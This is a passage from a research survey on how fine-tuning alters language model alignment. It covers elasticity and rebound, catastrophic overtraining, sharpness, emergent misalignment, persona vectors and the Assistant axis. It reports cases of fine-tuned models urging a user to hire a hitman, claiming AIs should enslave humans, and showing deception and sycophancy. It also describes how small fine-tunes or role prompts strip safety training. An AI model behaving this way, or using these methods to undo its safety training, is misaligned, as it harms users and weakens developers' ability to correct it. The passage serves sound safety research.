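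The synergistic core seems both unusually responsive to training and unusually easy to damage. If its heads matter because they combine information from many sources, separating them might remove the ability that makes them worth training. Routing avoids this problem by isolating subjects the model can mostly do without, such as virology. It may work less well for a behavior such as flattery, which shares many of its mechanisms with ordinary politeness and with taking a user's views into account.

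The extra compute needed also depends on how much a developer tries to separate. Reserving a few neurons for one subject wasted about 5 per cent of the training compute, while making nearly every connection sparse multiplied the compute at least a hundredfold. Some of that gap reflects immature training methods and hardware that runs dense networks more efficiently. The rest may come from giving up overlap, which lets an ordinary network use the same weights for many purposes.

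## Experiments on how fine-tuning takes hold and comes undone

Most developers correct a model by fine-tuning all its weights rather than by building in removable parts, and they need the correction to survive further training. Two lines of research suggest that long pre-training makes this harder. One concerns *elasticity*, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pre-trained behaviour. The other concerns *catastrophic overtraining*, in which a model with more pre-training performs worse after fine-tuning than one with less. Elasticity is mainly reversion and overtraining is fragility, so neither is clear evidence that language models resist change.

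### Training as compression

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains elasticity by treating a language model as a way of compressing text. An efficient code uses few bits for likely text and many for unlikely text. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store that token, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. Training raises the probability of the tokens that occur, which shortens the compressed text.

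Ji and colleagues treat pre-training and later fine-tuning as a single compression problem. The model has to fit all its training data with the same limited set of weights, so a better fit to one dataset may worsen the fit to another. They compare the pre-training text to a large city, and the alignment data (the examples that teach a model to be safe and helpful) to a village in the same region. The region has limited resources to divide, and its total output is highest if the city gets priority.

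To make this precise, they represent each dataset as a tree whose branches are the possible continuations of a text. They assume that a model captures only the top levels, and that larger models capture more levels.

### The elasticity theorem

The theorem concerns three datasets: a very large one, D₁ (pre-training), a much smaller one, D₂ (alignment), and a third that is smaller still, D₃ (a perturbation, such as a little further fine-tuning). Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, then for large k and small l

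dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". As the perturbation grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 1 trillion tokens and aligns it with 1 billion, so k is 1,000. Someone then fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of something else, and its fit to the pre-training text worsens by 0.0001 bits per token. Ignoring the constant factor, its fit to the alignment data worsens by 0.1 bits per token. The probability it typically gives the right token falls by about 7 per cent on the alignment data and 0.007 per cent on the pre-training text. Multiplying each dataset's size by its change in fit gives 100 million bits in both cases. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further,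 and they take the name "elasticity" from this comparison.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The datasets must be independent of one another, and the probabilities of their continuations must follow the same Pareto distribution, with a few very common continuations and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues name this distribution as the main limitation of their theory. The assumption that the model has learned all three datasets together may matter more, because real fine-tuning happens in sequence, and the developer has usually stopped training on the earlier data by then.

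The direction of the change is also unclear. Ji and colleagues define γ as a constant minus the compressed length per unit of text, so a higher value should mean better compression, but they treat a higher value as worse compression. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing the sizes of the two changes than for determining whether the fit improves or worsens.

### Resistance and rebound

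Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, which they call *resistance*, is that a model is easier to train back towards its pre-trained state than away from it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each part. They collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts and used them to train the other checkpoints. Training the first checkpoint on the second one's answers moves it further from the pre-trained state, and training the second on the first one's answers moves it back.

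They repeated this with datasets of general instructions, truthful answers and safe answers, for 27 comparisons in all. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, was lower in the backward direction every time, but the size of the gap varied widely. On general instructions, moving Llama 3 8B between its second and third checkpoints gave a loss of 0.227 backward and 0.323 forward. On truthful answers, the same comparison for Llama 2 7B gave 0.1719 backward and 0.1721 forward.

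The consistency is impressive, but a pull towards pre-training may not explain it. The two directions use different texts, and some texts are harder to predict than others. If a model's answers became more varied as fine-tuning went on, the forward direction would have a higher loss even if nothing pulled the model back.

The second prediction, *rebound*, is closer to what a developer would worry about. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. In one task the models learned to continue film reviews positively and then negatively, and in the other they learned to give safe answers and then unsafe ones. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour had better scores at first, but their scores fell faster during the second round of training and ended up worse than those of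 models trained on fewer. The decline eventually slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models being close to their pre-trained behaviour again.

A model with a high score can fall further, so a faster initial drop isn't surprising. This doesn't explain as easily why the better-trained models ended up worse.

Rebound was also faster in larger models (Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, after up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. Film-review experiments also showed elasticity in a 72-billion-weight model, with preference training, and when the order of positive and negative data was reversed. But larger models may rebound faster simply because they learn more from each example, including the examples that undo their earlier training.

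The effect of longer pre-training doesn't follow from the theorem either. In the proof, when k grows and the alignment dataset stays the same size, the change in fit to the alignment data shrinks roughly as 1/k and the change in fit to the pre-training data as 1/k². If the pre-training corpus in the example above were ten times larger, the same perturbation would change the fit to the alignment data by 0.01 bits instead of 0.1. Longer pre-training should therefore increase the ratio between the two changes without making the model lose alignment any faster.

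### Data or structure

The theorem doesn't refer to attention heads, concept directions or any other internal organisation, so it would apply equally to two models of the same size that organised their knowledge in completely different ways. If the theorem is the right explanation, elasticity comes from the amount of data, and emergent structure contributes little.

Later work suggests that the amount of data isn't the whole cause. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how the chance of an aligned answer changes during supervised fine-tuning. The change depends on two terms, a "driving force" from the new training data and a "rebound force" from the model's current predictions. In the simplest version, where aligned and non-aligned answers continue with different tokens, the rebound force is

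R = −p × (sum of aᵢ²) + (1 − p) × (sum of bᵢ²)

p is the chance that the answer will be aligned, aᵢ is the probability that token i comes next in an aligned answer, and bᵢ is that probability in a non-aligned answer. A sum of squared token probabilities is 1 if only one token is possible and 0.1 if ten are equally likely, so it measures how narrow the model's range of answers is.

For example, suppose p is 0.9 and non-aligned answers continue with any of ten equally likely tokens. If aligned answers have only two possible continuations, R is −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.44. If they also have ten, R is −0.08. The force against the aligned behaviour is 5.5 times as strong when the model has learned to express it in only a few ways. The two forces cancel if the new data match what the model already writes, so a model doesn't drift back without further training.

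The pre-training corpus doesn't appear in this formula. Under the formula, a strongly misaligned model also has a rebound force towards alignment. Huang and colleagues can't measure the forces directly in a large model, so they tested whether models behave as the formula predicts. They taught Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to give safe answers using four datasets, which ranged from a fixed template to answers in many styles. Then they trained the models on either unsafe answers or ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Among equally safe models, those that had learned from narrower data lost their safety faster in both cases. Models first trained to be misaligned also returned to normal after a few training steps on harmless data.

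The models rebounded quickly however long the first stage of training had lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues saw faster rebound after more training. The two teams used different data and measures, so the results may not truly contradict each other, but the discrepancy weakens the claim that stronger alignment reverts faster.

Huang and colleagues also found that reversing fine-tuning does not fully erase its effects. They trained a model towards a behaviour, trained it away again until its score was back near the original level, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the model relearned. A theory based only on models' tendency to return to their pre-trained behaviour would not predict that models with the same score relearn at different speeds. Developers can therefore restore lost safety training with fairly little retraining. But someone can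 also quickly bring back a fault that a developer seems to have removed, so a behavioural test alone is weak evidence that a correction is complete.

If alignment is fragile because its dataset is small, another option is to add alignment material to pre-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion weights. They added invented documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and acts well. These made up about 1 per cent of the training text. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The added documents reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, and from 40 to 6 per cent on scenarios the team had written no documents for.

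The difference remained after both models had the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, and the model without them did so 34 per cent of the time. This fits Ji and colleagues' view that what a model learns in pre-training lasts. Adding the documents lowered average performance on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

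Two other results fit that view less well. Adding 500 million tokens of these documents at the end of pre-training worked nearly as well as adding about ten times as many throughout. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 15.2 per cent with the late addition and 13.2 per cent with the full one. The timing of the data therefore matters as well as the amount, but the elasticity theorem does not account for timing. In the opposite experiment, documents about badly behaved AI systems raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent before post-training. After post-training, this model made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, although a pull towards pre-training should have led it to make more. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. They trained only one model per condition, so some of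 these differences may be chance.

### Keeping alignment through further training

A company that adapts an already aligned model usually can't change its pre-training, but it can choose which examples to train on. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that some harmless examples weaken safety much more than others. They measured the size of the gradient for each example, which shows how strongly that example would change the weights. They then fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 ordinary instructions chosen in different ways, and tested how often harmful requests got through:

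| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Models trained on the examples with the largest gradients also gave outputs closer to those of the pre-trained model than the other fine-tuned models did. Bach and colleagues take this as support for elasticity. However, when they compared the direction of the gradients with the direction back to the pre-trained weights, they found only modest correlations in the final layer, from 0.18 to 0.41, and none in the middle layers.

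Much of the damage may simply come from teaching the model to answer briefly. The examples with large gradients were often short-answer tasks, such as classification. Training a chat model that usually gives long answers to reply in one word requires large changes to its output, and the model could lose its habit of explaining refusals in the process. Bach and colleagues found that limiting the size of each update was not enough to solve the problem, so the content of the examples seems to matter too.

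Leaving out these examples is a practical remedy because it needs no special safety data. In a test with four tasks learned in sequence, harmful requests to Qwen3-4B then succeeded 6.0 per cent of the time, compared with 16.6 per cent after standard fine-tuning. Using the examples with the smallest gradients halved the rate to 3.0 per cent, but lowered performance on the new tasks by 1.8 points. Huang and colleagues' results suggest taking a precaution earlier, by teaching the aligned behaviour through varied examples instead of templates.

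### Catastrophic overtraining

The second line of research measures what happens to a model's other abilities. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. Afterwards, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training scored up to 3 per cent lower on a test of following instructions than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on science questions. It had fallen to the level of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens, half as much pre-training.

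The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. It also appeared when the model learned to answer questions about images, though only on some tests. With more pre-training, the model kept getting better at answering these questions but got worse at physical reasoning.

The checkpoints came from a single training run in which the *learning rate*, the size of each training step, fell over time. Later checkpoints therefore had both more training and a lower final learning rate. To separate their effects, Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

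They first added random Gaussian noise to every weight of these models. Noise of a fixed size raised perplexity more in models that had been pre-trained for longer, an effect they call *progressive sensitivity*. Suppose, with invented figures, that perplexity falls from 30 to 25 to 22 to 21 as pre-training is extended, while the same noise adds 1, 2, 4 and then 8. The noisy models then have perplexities of 31, 27, 26 and 29, so the third model is the best with noise, although the fourth was the best without it. In the experiments, larger noise made the perplexity of the noisy models start rising at an earlier stage of pre-training.

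When models with 30 million weights were fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate on mathematics, code or question answering, those pre-trained for longer again lost more general ability. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but could also leave the new task half-learned. For four of the six fine-tuning datasets shown, including mathematics and code, more pre-training eventually made the final models' general predictions worse, even when Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for the new task each time.

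The weights of a longer-trained model are easier to disturb, so the same training step does more damage. Following instructions depends partly on general abilities, which the fine-tuning had damaged. The lower score for following instructions is therefore a sign of fragility rather than resistance, even though the developer gets less of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

### Why more learning could bring more damage

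Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a simple network of two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, that learns to imitate a fixed linear transformation. Such a network learns the transformation's features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If σₙ is the strength of feature n, learning it reduces the network's error by σₙ². But the weights that carry the feature also amplify any noise. With d rows in each matrix and noise of typical size s, learning feature n changes the error of the noisy network by roughly

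(2ds² − σₙ) × σₙ

With d = 100 and s = 0.05, the term 2ds² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 reduces the noisy network's error by 3, while learning a feature of strength 0.3 increases it by 0.06. Since the network learns weak features last, further training eventually only increases the noisy network's error.

Fine-tuning works similarly in this model. A feature that the network never learned stays at zero, so fine-tuning can't damage it. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature from its old strength towards the strength the new task needs. This adds roughly the square of the difference to the error on the old task. A penalty for moving too far from the original weights delays the harm, but the network learns the new task less well.

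The theory directly links emergent structure to fragility, because every learned feature is one more thing that an intervention can damage. However, it covers only linear networks and doesn't address whether features overlap or form redundant copies. In a real network, some features might be much harder to damage than others.

### Learning rate or training length

Several groups have since found the same fragility, but they disagree about its cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied models with mostly 1 to 3 billion weights and attribute it largely to the falling learning rate. Their explanation uses *sharpness*, which measures how quickly a model's prediction error rises when its weights move away from where training left them. For small moves,

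forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × sharpness in that direction

Weak activation steering follows the same square law. If fine-tuning moves the weights of two models by the same distance, and one model is three times as sharp as the other, the sharper model forgets three times as much.

Sharpness should rise when the learning rate falls. At a learning rate of η, simple forms of training become unstable when sharpness exceeds about 2/η, because each step overshoots the bottom of the valley in the loss. Halving the rate doubles this limit, so the weights can settle in a narrower valley.

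SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, provided a useful test because its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it only at the end. Its sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply when the rate began to fall. At the same point, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped, and fine-tuning began to change the model's internal representations more. If the number of tokens were the main cause, all three should have risen steadily. Rofin and colleagues accept that this correlation doesn't prove that the falling rate is the cause.

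The number of tokens may still matter. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained longer were more sensitive. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of tokens from that of the learning rate.

Experiments that deliberately change the learning rate provide better evidence. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights and compared a constant learning rate with several falling ones. The constant rate produced worse base models but the best fine-tuned ones, which beat those from the best falling rate by 0.3 points at the smaller size and 1.1 at the larger. The lead was 0.7 points when they trained the smaller model on 2 trillion tokens.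 These gains are small, but they appeared in every setting tested, including with an extra stage of training on higher-quality data. Falling rates led to two to three times the sharpness.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, reduced sharpness directly. Each training step first moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the error most, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights that can change slightly without raising the error much. In a model with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on code then raised the error on general text by 0.1 instead of 0.5. The method also helped when applied only in a late stage of training, to an OLMo-2-1B model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, where it reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31 per cent.

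Watts and colleagues also compared models that predicted general text equally well before fine-tuning, and those with broader valleys still forgot less. The way a network stores what it has learned, which developers can influence, evidently affects its fragility too. This counts against a simple reading of the linear theory, in which fragility depends only on how much a model has learned. However, sharpness is a property of the weights as a whole, and none of these experiments shows which features or components make a model sharp.

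*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that switching gradually from pre-training to fine-tuning, rather than abruptly, reduced the damage in OLMo-1B. On one instruction dataset, the last checkpoint, which should have been the most overtrained, gave the best overall result. Part of the apparent fragility therefore comes from the abrupt switch that developers usually make.

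Other evidence is mixed on how general the effect is. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pre-training can make fine-tuning less stable in language models but made small vision models more stable. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), models with very long pre-training had larger gradients during further training, which may explain why they gained less from that training.

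Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in OLMo-7B models up to 3 trillion tokens. This might mean that larger models avoid the effect, or only that they need more training before it appears. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per weight, whereas 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per weight for a 7-billion-weight model. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, the larger model wouldn't reach that point until about 17.5 trillion tokens. That is not far beyond current practice, since Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion. But nobody has shown that the ratio determines the turning point, and Rofin and colleagues' results suggest that the learning rate could shift it a long way.

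### Where the two accounts conflict

The findings on elasticity and overtraining both suggest that longer pre-training causes problems, but they differ on which abilities are at risk. In the elasticity theorem, a larger pre-training corpus makes the model's fit to that corpus more stable, and its fit to the small alignment dataset degrades instead. By contrast, Springer and colleagues found that the longer they trained a model, the more the same disturbance worsened its fit to general text.

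The results probably conflict because the theorem assumes joint training. A model that still trains on the old data has to keep fitting them, so a large corpus of old data keeps it from changing much. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves out the old data, so only the shape of the error curve around the current weights limits how much the model forgets. Springer and colleagues' measurements are therefore a better guide to what happens to general abilities in practice.

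They also suggest another explanation for Ji and colleagues' finding that TinyLlama lost its aligned behaviour faster after longer pre-training. The longer pre-training may have made the model more fragile, with weights that were easier to disturb. If so, a few negative examples would have changed its behaviour faster even without any pull towards the pre-trained state.

The accounts differ more clearly on model size. Ji and colleagues found that larger models rebound faster, so the problem should get worse as models grow. In the overtraining experiments, the 7-billion-weight models were the ones that avoided the damage. Both could be true of the same model. A developer could then adapt it through fine-tuning and it would keep its general abilities, but it would quickly lose its safety training.

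Researchers could use Watts and colleagues' method to test whether fragility causes the rebound. They could pre-train two models on the same text, one with ordinary training and one with the sharpness-reducing method, then align both with the same data and try to reverse the alignment. Both models would have the same ratio of pre-training to alignment data, so the elasticity theorem gives no reason to expect a difference. If the less sharp model kept its alignment longer, developers could make corrections more durable by changing how they pre-train, without a larger alignment dataset.

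## Experiments in which narrow fine-tuning changes broad behaviour

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training examples. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to questions on other subjects. Researchers have traced much of this change to directions in the model's activations that represent kinds of character, and developers can use the same directions to detect the change and partly reverse it.

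### Insecure code

Betley et al. first reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. On new programming tasks, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. But it also told a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman, and wrote that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. A follow-up in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), reported a rate of about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

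Betley and colleagues compared the model trained on insecure code with others trained on secure code, on compliance with harmful requests, or on the same insecure code but with the user asking for the flaws, for example to teach a security class. None of the others became similarly misaligned. The teaching version is the most informative control because the code was the same, so the difference must come from the request. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. Slipping flaws into the code of someone who trusts the assistant seems malicious, while supplying them for a lesson does not.

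Two later results weaken this control. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from its training prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, and measured misalignment rates of 1.8 to 5.2 per cent after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the teaching version, the reverse of the original order.

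Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or number sequences written by a model told to be evil has the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. The effect also occurs in base models, so safety training can't be the only cause. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, they take this result as a sign that the model already has a representation of broad misalignment that training can easily strengthen.

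### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer while the model processed pre-training text. This gave them 2.1 million latents.
2. They ran the original and the misaligned models on the same test questions and measured how much each latent's average activation had risen.
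3. They took the 1,000 latents with the largest rises and steered the original model along each one.
4. They kept the ten that most increased misalignment while leaving at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent, and checked that steering the opposite way reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.
5. They read the texts that activated these ten most strongly.

The most powerful latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that give a model a character to play in order to get round its safety training. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. In their set of fine-tuned models, the rise in the toxic persona latent's activation alone separated the misaligned from the aligned without error.

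This suggests a simple mechanism. A model learns to represent many kinds of character in pre-training because many kinds of people wrote its training text. When a developer fine-tunes it on bad advice, strengthening a character who would give such advice is an easy way to reduce the training error. That character also behaves badly on other subjects, so the model starts to do so too.

Wang and colleagues selected the ten latents for their effect on misalignment, so it's unsurprising that steering along them affects it. The stronger evidence is that the same latents had this effect in models trained on different data. There is also a clue in the reasoning models' written reasoning, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" after training on wrong answers.

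In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering aligned models along a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, and steering misaligned models the other way brought them almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the features originate in pre-training, though it doesn't prove that those documents created them.

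### A shared direction

If fine-tuning strengthens something that already exists, models trained on different bad examples should change in similar ways. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that they do. Nadaf tested this with three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The shifts in their activations had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. But all three started from the same model, so the result doesn't show that unrelated models share a direction.

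Nadaf also looked for the shared structure before any harmful fine-tuning. The original model processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf summarised these differences as a four-dimensional subspace. The subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with about 0.0008 (4/5,120) expected for random four-dimensional subspaces of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

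Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the shared subspace to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

This is strong evidence of a causal role, but the intervention also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf can't tell whether the intervention removed a structure specific to misalignment or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. The random subspace was also a weak comparison, because it may have carried much less of the model's normal activity.

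### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic turned the idea of character directions into a general procedure in 2025. *Persona vectors* are steering vectors for character traits, and a developer can produce one from nothing more than a description of the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents them as a way to monitor and control character without retraining. The procedure runs as follows:

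1. The developer describes a trait, such as flattery, in ordinary language.
2. A language model turns the description into instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and questions likely to reveal it.
3. The target model answers the questions under both sets of instructions.
4. The persona vector v is the average activation over answers that show the trait minus the average over answers that don't.
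5. To monitor the trait, the developer tracks the dot product v·h during a conversation, or compares its average before and after fine-tuning.
6. To reduce the trait, the developer subtracts a multiple of v while the model runs, or steers during fine-tuning so that the trait never develops.

Steering during fine-tuning works in an unexpected direction. The developer adds the unwanted trait's vector while the model trains, then removes it afterwards. Suppose that fitting the training data requires a shift of s along v, and that the steering already supplies c. The weights then have to learn only the rest:

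shift learned by the weights = s − c

If c equals s, training does not push the weights along v, and the finished model shows no shift once the steering is removed. If the developer instead steers away from the trait, c is negative. With c = −s, the weights learn a shift of 2s, so the finished model shifts twice as far toward the trait as it would have without steering.

Nadaf describes an experiment by Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt that fits this simple picture. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised its misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. Drake and Eberstadt trained only one model per condition, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

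More than one direction can produce the same trait. Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective for movement along the persona vector, but it failed because training moved the model along other directions that had the same effect. A developer who monitors only one persona vector could therefore miss a change in behaviour that occurs along another direction.

### The Assistant axis

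A model can also leave its usual character without any change to its weights. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis*, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 roles and recorded its average activations for each. The *Assistant axis* is the average activation for the model's default character minus the average over the roles it fully adopted. This axis closely matched the direction along which the roles' activations varied most. Consultants and reviewers were near the Assistant end, and ghosts and bards were at the other.

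At least part of this axis existed before post-training. Steering base models towards the Assistant end made them more often complete "My job is to" with helpful occupations, such as therapist or consultant. This agrees with Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that vectors from early pre-training could still steer the finished model.

In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when the subject was coding or writing. They moved away from it when a user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Lu and colleagues call this *persona drift*, a term that may suggest more gradual movement than they found. The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it moved from one turn to the next. The model seems mostly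 to respond to that latest message, while the conversation itself becomes more extreme.

A model's distance from the Assistant end of the axis after a first turn of role-play correlated moderately with how often it then answered harmful requests (r = 0.39 to 0.52). The model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, although both roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

To keep models in character, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which sets a minimum τ for the activation's component along the axis v:

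new h = h − v × min(v·h − τ, 0)

If v has length 1 and τ is 10, an activation with a component of 6 along v is raised to 10, and one with a component of 14 is unchanged. Ordinary steering changes both activations. Capping several neighbouring layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that assign the model a harmful character. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly.

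This result is encouraging because much of the steering described earlier damaged abilities. But Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum using these same tests, which probably makes the trade-off look better than it would on new ones. Without capping, these prompts had succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after a 60 per cent reduction.

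The axis also isn't the whole explanation for emergent misalignment. The subspace that Nadaf removed during fine-tuning overlapped with the Assistant direction (average cosine 0.565), but misalignment still fell to zero when Nadaf removed only the part that didn't overlap.

### Which models and which questions

Emergent misalignment is much more common in some models than in others. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained each open model on insecure code in two separate runs. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (the largest) became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one. Across all 13 models, the effect tended to grow with size (r = 0.67). Training on bad medical advice produced the effect in all 12 open models, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

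The correlation for code depends mainly on the few models above 200 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein also set a separate learning rate for each model. Lowering GPT-4o's rate to 3 per cent of the default removed about three-quarters of its misalignment, so differences in learning rate could explain some of the apparent effect of size.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used the same training settings for eight open models and 13 datasets, and found no clear relationship with size. Their largest model had 70 billion weights, so this doesn't contradict a jump above 200 billion. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on 3,202 test items outside the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, the shift is

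(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 50 to 60 per cent gives 0.2, and so does a rise from zero to 20 per cent. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the results were:

| Model | Average shift | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 |
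| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 |

The two newest models changed least, but they may not be safer to fine-tune. They also lost almost no coherence, so the training may have affected them less overall. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. In Qwen3.8-27B, they added no matrices to an important part of 48 of the 64 layers. It is harder to argue that the training barely affected Gemma-4-31B, because its shift on deception was 0.425.

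The loss of coherence also complicates the measurements. Most studies have another model score each answer for harm and coherence, then discard the incoherent ones. Suppose a model gives 10 misaligned answers and 90 good ones. If 40 of the good answers become incoherent after more training, the measured rate of misalignment rises from 10 per cent to 10 out of 60, or about 17 per cent, although the number of misaligned answers hasn't changed. Without the filter, however, a model that had only become incoherent could be mistaken for a misaligned one.

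The choice of questions matters at least as much. GPT-4o's rate was 20 per cent on the eight selected questions but 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Domingues and colleagues found that the eight questions predicted the overall size of the change well but its kind poorly. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of zero on the eight questions but increased discrimination by 0.18.

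The structure shared across these varied results is probably a small family of related directions, which different datasets strengthen in different proportions, rather than a single direction. Wang and colleagues had already found that their latents produced different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering along the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering along one of the sarcasm latents did increase factual errors.

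### Reversing the change

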